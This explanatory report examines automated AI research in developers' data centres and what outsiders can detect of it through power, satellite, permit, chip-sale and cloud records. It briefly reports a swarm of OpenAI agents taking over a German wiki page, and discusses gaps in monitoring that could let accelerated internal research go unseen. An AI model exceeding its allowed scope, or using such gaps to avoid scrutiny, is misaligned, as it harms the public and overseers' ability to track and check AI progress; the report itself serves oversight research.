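# Automated AI research inside developers' own data centres, and what outsiders can see of it

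## What automated AI research and internal deployment are

Automated AI research is research and engineering on AI models that AI systems do partly or fully in place of people. The idea is decades old, but its use at the present scale is recent. Developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, often give new models to their own staff before releasing them to customers. Staff use these models to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next generation, on computers the developer already runs.

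Narrower forms of automated AI research have existed for some time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, mentions programs that search automatically for good network designs and tools that tune the settings of a training run. Each of those did a single job. Developers now use agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor. The same agent can fix a script and monitor a training run.

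### What a developer's computers do

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, and also the work developers do with it. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, give or take half a million. One million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs of GPT-4's size.

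Some of those chips are used for large training runs, each of which produces a new model from a large amount of data. Others run small experiments to test whether a change is worth making at full scale. Epoch AI notes that experiments done to prepare for a large run are commonly called "derisking runs". The rest of the work is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Customers trigger inference when they ask a chatbot a question, and so do staff and the agents they leave running.

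Training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. The chips spend much of their time during this stage running inference to produce those attempts.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving its products. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training runs for the models it released. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. The gap in computation is probably smaller than the gap in spending, because experiments leave chips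 idle more often than final runs do. Even so, most research spending already goes to jobs other than final runs, and an agent could set up and start many of those other jobs.

Chips also move easily from one use to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example from August 2026, when the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed chips to other models.

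### One research cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model makes mistakes in long calculations because its training data contain too few worked solutions. OpenAI uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort the work that follows into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

Research first requires deciding which ideas deserve the limited supply of chips, and people still make that decision. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what agents write. That may change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases better than human experts did.

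The next step is to design the experiment, which here means planning to train two small models, one on the usual data and one with extra worked solutions, and compare them. People and agents share this step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 project in which agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

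Agents contribute most at the building stage, where they write the code for the two runs and can also write the worked solutions. At a July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an employee of a leading developer described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. The anecdote appears in the workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026).

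Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but it can also require watching thousands of chips for signs of trouble. Agents now do much of the monitoring and repair. In one case Anthropic reports, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

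When the two small models are ready, agents can plot the results and look for patterns across runs. People once had to judge models' answers, but other language models now grade them at very large scale. People still mostly decide which results to believe. Agents also do some of the communication, although the scheme's last phase includes reports on decisions that people have made.

If the extra solutions help, the team tries them at a larger scale and then adds them to the next big training run. People decide whether to scale up, pause or release. Staff then use the new model as the agent for the next round of hunches. Stix and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing loop because each model helps to build its successor, and a better successor can take over more of the steps.

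Anthropic says that in engineering, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. It claims less for research, where it says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. In both kinds of work, Claude still falls well short at choosing goals. This is a company's account of its own product, but it agrees fairly well with what Toner and colleagues heard from researchers at several developers, who found the models most useful for engineering, especially coding.

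### Two definitions of internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use the model too. Researchers disagree about whether a publicly available model can count. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) reject this definition and include any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, which are tasks that materially shape its AI research, development or operational infrastructure. Their list includes AI research itself, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure.

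Suppose that a coding model maintains the program that will train its successor. In March, only the developer's staff can use the model. In April, the developer starts selling access to it, but the model keeps maintaining the training program as before. The internal deployment ended in April under the exclusive definition, but continued under the definition by task. The second answer seems more sensible, because neither the work nor its effect on the next model has changed. This example is close to real cases. OpenAI has said that its research team used Codex, a coding agent that it also sells, to monitor and debug a training run.

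Stix and colleagues could reply that they define deployment for *systems*, and that a system includes prompts and connected databases as well as the model. A public model that the developer has connected to its private code, and given its own instructions and permissions, could then count as a separate system that only the developer has. This makes the definition work in some cases, but each one requires an argument about where one system stops and the next begins.

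A system can also meet the exclusive definition but not the definition by task. Meta built a tool called TestGen-LLM, which wrote software tests for Instagram and Facebook, and kept it in-house. It would probably fail the second definition, because testing social media apps does not shape AI development.

For anyone asking whether research has sped up, what a model is used for matters more than who else can use it. Exclusivity still matters, because outsiders can't test a model until they have access to it. OpenAI's staff, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Charnock and colleagues don't deny this, but they prefer to call such systems "unreleased models" and to treat the difficulty of judging their capabilities as a related but distinct problem. Even when a model has been released and outsiders know roughly what it can do, they still don't know what its maker does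 with it.

### Automation, acceleration and an intelligence explosion

Automation means that AI systems do research work in place of people. Acceleration is an increase in the rate of AI progress relative to an earlier rate, so a doubling is 2x. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better successors so quickly that years of progress take months or less. The phrase comes from the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would "unquestionably" cause one.

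Definitions of automated AI research differ on whether it must speed up progress. Toner and colleagues define it as any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field, so an agent that took over half of a laboratory's coding without speeding anything up would not qualify. Chan and colleagues define automation as using AI to carry out parts of the research process, whether or not progress speeds up.

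AI research can be automated without speeding up. A team might have enough chips for twenty experiments a month, and engineers who need the whole month to write the code for them. If agents take over the coding and finish it in a day, the coding is fully automated, but the chips still run only twenty experiments a month. The next model will arrive no sooner unless the team chooses better experiments or finds a way to run each one with less compute.

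If coding takes half of a project's time and agents reduce that half to nothing, the project goes twice as fast, and further improvements in coding can't speed it up any more. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic reports running into this limit when agents began to produce more code than people could comfortably review. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of agent activity.

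Acceleration doesn't have to lead to an explosion, since a laboratory could move to 2x and stay there. An explosion requires gains that compound, with each better model speeding up work on the next by more than enough to offset whatever is getting harder. Toner and colleagues sketch how this might happen. Agents add perhaps 20% to researchers' productivity at first, then multiply it by 10, by 100 and by 1,000 as they learn to do the remaining tasks. They also describe a "fizzle", in which agents take over more and more of the work, but their discoveries are too small to drive further gains and capabilities level off. In an "expanding pie", progress may be very rapid but keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

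The workshop's participants disagreed about which path is most likely. The report concludes that new data may not settle the question in advance, because each camp can explain away evidence for the other's view. For example, one observer may see a task that agents can't yet do as a lasting bottleneck, while another sees it as the next task they will learn.

### Who is outside, and what they learn

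Outsiders are all those without access to a developer's internal systems. What they normally learn depends a good deal on who they are.

- Governments receive what the law obliges developers to file, which in some places includes summaries about internal use, and whatever developers volunteer. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let British and American government testers probe non-public versions of their safeguards.
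- Independent evaluators get a temporary look inside, by agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a report published in May 2026.
- Independent researchers without such access work from public traces. Epoch AI builds its estimates from power figures, financial filings and its own study of data centres.
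- Competitors read the same material and can query one another's released models. Denain and Wu add rumour to the list, along with the plain knowledge that something is possible.
- Journalists have company announcements, sources and accidents. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) covered OpenAI's own figures on agent use, and in the same article mentioned evidence that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had failed to disclose.
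- The public has the released models, the documents that accompany them and the news.

Toner and colleagues found that outside knowledge of automated research in particular depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Suppose agents inside one developer sped up research 2x, and later 10x, using chips the company already had. Could anyone on this list distinguish this from ordinary laboratory work, and by what signs?

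## The argument that it would look like ordinary laboratory work

The first writers to imagine self-improving AI pictured a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code, unseen, on whatever computer it occupies, and gets better at rewriting it each time. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) debated such a process in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* calls this picture mythology and contrasts it with current practice, in which specialised tools are taking over research tasks piece by piece.

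A neural network's abilities lie in billions of numbers set by training, not in code it could edit to improve itself. A developer who wants a much better network usually trains a new one for months on a large cluster. If every round of improvement needs another big training run, improvement should be slow, and outsiders should be able to see it coming, because large clusters are hard to hide.

The research non-profit Forethought examined the claim about slowness in a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that once AI does all the research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six doublings, because the developer has to use one to shorten the training run instead of making the model smarter,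 so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

The delay is greater if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs still last 100 days. In one version of Forethought's spreadsheet model, progress runs away after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. If training runs initially last 30 days, the time with retraining falls to 10 months. Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper inference, don't require retraining. So retraining would probably slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

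In the same model, an intelligence explosion needs no new construction that outsiders could see, because the compute that trained the first fully automated researcher also does the later research and retraining. The essay *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, from Situational Awareness, similarly argues that automated researchers would only need to speed up existing trends in algorithms, with "no sci-fi required".

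### The reply in four premises

Several writers have made parts of a reply to the reassuring view. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Automated research runs on machines the developer already has.
2. What outsiders can observe of those machines is their capacity, and not what the developer does with it.
3. Gains from the research need not appear in products.
4. The insiders who know about it need not tell anyone.

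Therefore, outsiders could not distinguish automated research, even research that had sped up a great deal, from a laboratory's normal work.

The premises support a slightly weaker conclusion, that outsiders might be unable to detect the acceleration. Even if gains *need not* appear in products and insiders *need not* talk, a product or an employee could still reveal it. How likely outsiders are to miss it depends on what power data, products and employees reveal in practice. Stix and colleagues are more confident about the most advanced internal systems, and think it will be "impossible to confidently extrapolate" the uses and risks of these systems, especially from outside.

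The premises also leave out customers. A chip running an agent for the developer can't serve a customer at the same time, so customers may notice a change even if they don't know the cause.

### Whether the existing machines are enough

Premise 1 is true in the sense that agents need no special hardware. The chips that answer customers can run them too.

Developers can move chips between uses every day. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses all its nodes (groups of eight chips) to serve customers when demand is high in the daytime, then moves some to research and training at night. Over one day in February 2025, customers used 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average, which left an average of about 18% of the peak number free for other work.

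The word "has" in the premise should be read loosely. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. These companies know how much capacity they have rented out, so they are better informed than most outsiders. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory instead use their parent companies' enormous fleets of hardware. Google could give DeepMind more chips without buying any, by taking them from its cloud business or other AI products.

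It's less clear that the existing machines are enough for a *large* acceleration, because agents need chips both to think and to test their ideas. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that builds training data for automating software engineering, says that automating the research effort alone is useful but won't drive enormous progress. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who takes an intelligence explosion much more seriously, calls limited compute the strongest objection to one that relies on software alone. If they are right, premise 1 still holds, but the hidden acceleration might be modest.

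Developers are also adding compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Agents will therefore probably run on a mixture of old and new machines. Premise 1 is best read as a claim about what a developer *could* do without building anything, and read that way it seems sound.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators (AI chips), all serving customers, which together draw at most 140 megawatts (MW), or 1.4 kilowatts each. These round numbers are illustrative, and the power figure is a little low. SemiAnalysis' *100000 H100 Clusters* reports that a cluster of this size needs over 150 MW of data-centre capacity and uses 1.59 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 180 MW. The developer then moves 10% of the chips, which draw at most 14 MW, from customers to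 internal agents.

The number of agents that 10,000 chips can run depends partly on how many tokens each chip produces. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write. DeepSeek's service produced 168 billion output tokens in a day on an average of 1,814 chips, or about 1,070 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce 10.7 million tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses 35 tokens a second as a rough minimum for acceptable service. If each agent works at that speed, the chips could run about 306,000 agents at once.

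This number depends heavily on the assumptions. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports only 74.2 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens a second, compared with a peak of 1,376 across all the settings tested. The benchmark prices "total tokens", so these figures appear to include input tokens, which outnumber output tokens eight to one in its requests. SemiAnalysis' total for the newer H200 chip at the same speed per user is 982.

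| Basis for the estimate | Output tokens per second per chip | Speed of each agent (tokens per second) | Agents on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | 1,070 | 35 | 306,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, H200 | about 109 | 50 | about 22,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, H100 | about 8 | 50 | about 1,650 |

Long documents and code files reduce the number too. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second when each request contains 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion at 25,000 tokens (a typical length for coding agents), and 500 million at 128,000. The most capable models are probably also larger and more expensive to run than DeepSeek's. The first row of the table is therefore probably several times too high for research agents.

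Even so, a few thousand agents is a lot of labour. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second produces about 3 million a day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 would need between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in an eight-hour day, on software tasks the model can manage. One agent would then do roughly 0.4 to 4 person-days of such work every day.

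The site's power draw barely changes, since the 10,000 chips ran inference before the move and still do, though they might be busier. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* says that data centres typically use 50–60% of their power capacity for cloud computing and over 80% for AI training. If the agents raised the use of these chips from 55% to 80%, the chips' draw would rise from 7.7 to 11.2 MW, an increase equal to 2.5% of the site's 140 MW.

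Customers would notice more, because they would have lost a tenth of their chips. The developer might tighten usage limits, raise prices or move people to smaller models, but developers have reasons to do all of these anyway. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. If one developer's customers and chips follow the same trends, losing a tenth of the chips would reduce supply relative to demand about as much as five weeks of ordinary growth does. Anthropic has already cut quotas at peak hours and encouraged people to use its models at other times. Epoch AI also expects prices for large models to rise if demand keeps outpacing supply. Customers can infer from tighter limits that chips are scarce, but not who is using them.

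A much bigger shift would be harder to miss. Taking half the chips would immediately squeeze customers as much as nearly eight months of demand growth, and rising demand would be a poor explanation if competitors' limits stayed the same. The developer could avoid this by moving slowly. If its fleet is growing quickly, it can leave customers' existing chips alone and give agents a larger share of each month's new ones.

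### Four cases

The argument is easiest to accept when agents assist human staff, because this is already ordinary laboratory work. Agents share the developer's existing chips with everyone else, and their effect on progress may be fairly small. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated that current systems speed up progress by less than 50% overall. He was commenting on *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional.

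Full automation on the existing cluster is a harder case for the argument. The developer still builds nothing, so premise 1 holds, and the power drawn may look much the same. But Kokotajlo expects progress to speed up dramatically around this point, which makes it harder to keep the gains out of products. The agents would also need far more than a tenth of the chips, which customers help pay for. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion could begin here without any outward sign, but the argument becomes less convincing the longer the explosion continues.

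If the developer builds a new cluster for agents, premise 1 is false. Outsiders can see the construction and some of the spending, so they know that capacity has grown, but they don't know why. Agents don't need tens of thousands of chips working as a single machine. Epoch AI calculates that one rack of 72 chips serves hundreds of users at once. Racks that serve agents could look just like racks that serve customers. The argument therefore fails as stated, but its conclusion partly holds.

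This argument fails most clearly for a record-size training run. SemiAnalysis estimates that the servers for a 100,000-chip training cluster cost over $4 billion, and says that the chips generally have to sit close together to exchange data quickly. The chips also work in step, so their power draw jumps up and down. A Google chart in SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* shows swings of about 15 MW at an AI data centre, compared with 1.5 MW at a cloud data centre. Outsiders would have good reason to suspect a very large run, but they would not learn whether people or agents had designed it. A developer whose agents had made training more efficient might also not need a record-size run.

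### What counts as ordinary

What counts as ordinary laboratory work may itself be changing. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball argues that automation is unlikely to happen "in one recognizably discrete event" and that in an important sense it is already happening. He compares the public to someone at the roadside who sees one Bugatti go past at 200 miles per hour and another, a few minutes later, at 300. A motorsport fan would know that the second speed is close to a world record, but the bystander just sees two very fast cars.

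Ball cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people at a single laboratory make AI about four times more efficient each year. Ball imagines that automated researchers might raise this to 4.8 times, or to eight. After six months, the total gain would be 2 times at the original rate, 2.2 times at the 4.8 rate and 2.8 times at the eightfold rate. An outsider would struggle to detect the difference between 2 and 2.2 even with good data.

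Releases have sped up in a similar way. Ball says new models used to arrive every six to nine months, then every three to four months once developers had learned to train models to reason at length. His cautious forecast is that automated research will produce a noticeably better model every one or two months. People used to the previous pace might see this as more of the same.

This is a problem for the argument as well as for observers. If "ordinary" means whatever laboratories currently do, automated research will look ordinary by definition once every laboratory does it. The claim is only worth testing against a fixed baseline, such as the rate of progress in 2024. Gradual change is easier to see against such a baseline because it accumulates. After two years, an eightfold annual gain has produced four times as much total improvement as a fourfold one. The result still depends on the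 measure used. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, report that Epoch AI's capability index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own figures suggested that its latest models had started a steeper trend.

Ball also allows for a change in what AI is, not just in how fast it improves, which he compares to a Bugatti that learns to fly. A bystander would notice that change. Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, expects something similar. In a post quoted by Transformer, he wrote that progress might be harder to track from outside while AI automates AI research, but that it will be "obvious to everyone" once automated researchers start on the rest of the economy.

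### Concealed, or only unreported

"Looks ordinary" could mean that a developer hides what it is doing, or that it doesn't report it. Ball writes that automation will happen almost entirely "behind closed doors", but he also points out that every leading developer has publicly made it a goal. The two claims are consistent because outsiders know about the plan but mostly don't know how many chips the agents use or how much they speed up the work.

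Concealment takes more effort than simply failing to report. In the example above, the developer might keep usage limits unchanged at a loss so that nobody asks where the chips went. The motive for not reporting can also be mundane. Ball suggests that developers releasing better models every month or two may choose not to raise the version number each time, for marketing reasons. That would make progress look slower than it is, even if nobody intended to mislead.

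There are also reasons to expect more deliberate secrecy later. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) asks why a company would release an automated researcher that could help its competitors catch up. Most of the researchers Transformer interviewed thought companies were not yet hiding much better models, since their valuations depend on investors believing they are ahead. Erdil said companies don't release such models because "they don't have it". Davidson thought the incentives might change once internal systems were driving most of the progress.

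The argument requires only that the research go unreported, since none of its premises requires anyone to lie. Asking the developer might then be enough to find out about it, but if the developer is concealing the research, its answer is of little use unless someone can check it. Ball compares disclosure without checking to requiring Walmart to publish its income when no auditors exist.

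## What can be observed of a data centre from outside

Looking at a developer's data centres is one way to check its account of itself. Building a large AI data centre involves local officials, power companies, chipmakers and lenders, who all keep records. Outsiders have used these records to estimate fairly well how many chips the largest sites contain, but they have learned much less about what the chips are used for.

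### Satellite images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of diesel backup generators, and a substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse but frequent, so analysts use them to work out when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To count fans, they need commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel or better.

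The fans matter because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

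IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

A cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure to compare with, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure, although Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

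Analysts' estimates can be further off if they misidentify the cooling equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the coolers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for one building. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

Cooling capacity can also be a poor guide to IT power. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches a permit. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building there only 79 MW of IT power, so that figure can't have been based on the towers alone.

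Parked cars and construction equipment help analysts judge whether a building has opened, and drone footage can help too. But images show little about what the building is used for, because chips need the same cooling equipment whether they are serving customers or running agents.

### Permits

Permits show what a company plans to build, sometimes before there is anything to photograph. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup to cover a site's peak load, so generator capacity can be used to estimate total power. This method is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI sites have much less backup. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

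Construction plans can change, as when Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. Local governments also differ in what they publish. For both reasons, Epoch AI checks permits against images and company statements. A permit can identify a building's owner, but it doesn't list the jobs the computers will run.

### A worked example

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a site in Texas with eight buildings, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The estimate can be reconstructed roughly like this:

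1. Satellite images show land clearing in May 2024. By June 2025 the first building looked nearly finished, with its chillers in place.
2. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, from company reports, cooling equipment and chip numbers. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. About 103 MW of this is IT power, which matches a figure from Crusoe, the company developing the site.
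3. Epoch AI thinks the first building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That works out at about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other computing hardware.
4. Each chip has about 2.5 times the peak performance of an H100, so the building has about 127,000 H100-equivalents.
5. Eight such buildings have 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's estimates are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4, so Abilene's true IT power could be from about 590 to 1,150 MW. This estimate is probably much more accurate than that. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW per building.

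The opening dates are less certain. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026, but on 22 April Oracle said 200 MW was operational, which suggests that only the first two buildings were running. Epoch AI estimated a November opening for the last two buildings by assuming they would take as long to finish as Building 3 had.

Ranking sites is harder than estimating their size. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first at 1,037 MW and developer SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. A later Epoch AI update puts Colossus 2 first at 1,246 MW. These gaps are smaller than the usual margin of error.

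Power is also an imperfect guide to compute. New Carlisle has about 25% more IT power than Abilene but only 818,000 H100-equivalents, presumably because its chips do less computation per watt. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from what the owner was acquiring a quarter earlier, and a wrong guess makes the compute estimate wrong too.

### Grid connections and electricity use

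A substation limits how much power a site can draw from the grid. Abilene had a 200 MW substation, enough for its first two buildings, and later added a 1 GW one. Grid operators also sometimes publish large new connections. But substations and grid records don't show electricity that a site generates itself, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* says that at least three of the project's seven US sites will use their own gas plants. Gas turbines, however, require air quality permits.

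Epoch AI says AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. At Abilene, that would mean about 490 to 660 MW for the computing hardware, and the difference is enough to run about 80,000 of the site's chips. A utility can read the meter, so it knows the total much more precisely.

Even an exact power total reveals little about what the computers are being used for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power consumption alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Small jobs also barely change the total. Training BLOOM, an openly available language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is less than a five-thousandth of Abilene's IT power.

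### Chip sales and export records

Analysts can also estimate computing capacity by multiplying the number of chips of each type that manufacturers have sold by that type's published performance. This gives a total for the world, and sometimes for a company, but not for a particular site. Comparing the world total with surveys of individual sites also shows how much capacity the surveys miss.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assembled data on about 500 systems from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. They estimate that these made up 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025. Coverage ranged from about 43% for Meta to none for Apple, with 20% for Microsoft and 10% for Amazon's cloud business. They found between 20% and 37% of all H100s, but less than 4% of Google's own TPU chips.

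The gaps may exist because companies keep systems private so that competitors remain unsure of their position, or because they announce only their largest ones. Pilz and colleagues could match only about half of the largest known training runs to a system in their data, and found official confirmation for one third. Outsiders therefore have little chance of locating small experiments.

Epoch AI's newer survey, which uses satellite images and permits, does considerably better. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so it probably missed between 21% and 70%. Sites below 100 MW are especially hard to find, and one of them could easily hold the 10,000 chips that the developer gave to agents in the earlier example.

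Export records cover even less, because they include only chips that cross borders. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Ansari notes that the controls alone don't let anyone verify who is using a chip after the sale, or for what. The controls may also discourage openness. Pilz and colleagues suggest that Chinese owners have become more secretive to avoid American scrutiny, and say that Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024.

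### Company accounts

Listed companies report their capital spending, which analysts can convert into capacity. Quartz (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $413 billion in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utilities. If all $413 billion had gone into AI data centres, it would have paid for about 11 GW. The real number must be lower, since these companies also spend on other things.

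Such conversions are rough. Pilz and colleagues say their estimates of hardware costs could be off by about a factor of three in either direction, partly because buyers negotiate discounts in private. Statements about individual sites, like Oracle's about Abilene, are more useful. Financial accounts may also separate research spending from the cost of serving customers, but a research budget doesn't show whether people or agents used the chips.

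### The records of cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes what companies record when they rent chips to developers. Their bills show what hardware a customer has rented and for how many hours. To keep their services running, the companies also monitor power use and traffic between machines, and some monitor how busy each chip is. By design, they normally can't inspect a customer's code or data.

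A cloud provider's billing records should give a nearly exact count of the chip-hours a job used. The provider can estimate how many operations the job took by multiplying those chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed the customer achieves. That fraction is the main source of error. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that providers could probably recognise large-scale training and inference from data they already have, but couldn't confirm which code or data a job used.

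Each provider knows only about its own machines, and Google and Meta can use their own data centres, where no outside provider keeps records. Other outsiders don't normally get providers' records, and may not even know who is renting a site, because these arrangements are often secret. The company using a site may also not be its owner. Epoch AI, for example, lists Colossus 1 as a SpaceXAI site that Anthropic uses.

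### Telling training from inference

Training and inference make different demands on chips. Training repeats a cycle: the model processes some data (the forward pass), the software works out how the model's parameters should change (the backward pass), and then the software updates them. Inference needs only the forward pass. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through the cycle together about once a second, computing intensively and then exchanging results.

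Researchers have tried to detect this difference in several ways. Ansari reports results for classifiers that use the kinds of data cloud providers collect. Rahman and Tajdari used counters built into Nvidia chips that measure things like power, temperature and memory use (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a power meter for an entire data centre and adapted a method from sonar to follow the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

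| Signal | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster and machine data, reported by Ansari | Recognising AI training across ten model architectures | 95% accuracy |
| Counters on the chip, Rahman and Tajdari | Training or not, on nine models of chip | 98.2% accuracy |
| Probe on one chip's power cables, Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference or non-AI work, in 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy |
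| Meter for a whole site, Kimpson and colleagues | One dominant training run or inference, in simulated five-minute recordings | at least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |

Most of these methods need access to the chips or to a provider's records. A power meter for the whole site doesn't, but the evidence for it is the weakest because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility. The meter would also need to take at least two readings a second, far more than billing requires. If 1% of five-minute recordings produced a false alarm, a site doing only inference would have about three false alarms a day, so the researchers combine many recordings before drawing a conclusion.

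The simulated site also differs from a laboratory running many experiments. A single job, either a large training run or inference, gets 90% of the peak power. In both cases, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adjust already trained models, share the rest. The detector is meant to find the large training run among these smaller jobs, but an agent's experiments would mostly be smaller jobs themselves.

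The detector also recognises a rhythm, and other work can have a similar one. Kimpson and colleagues say that running a model on large batches of test questions may be one example. This is inference, but it is also an ordinary part of AI research.

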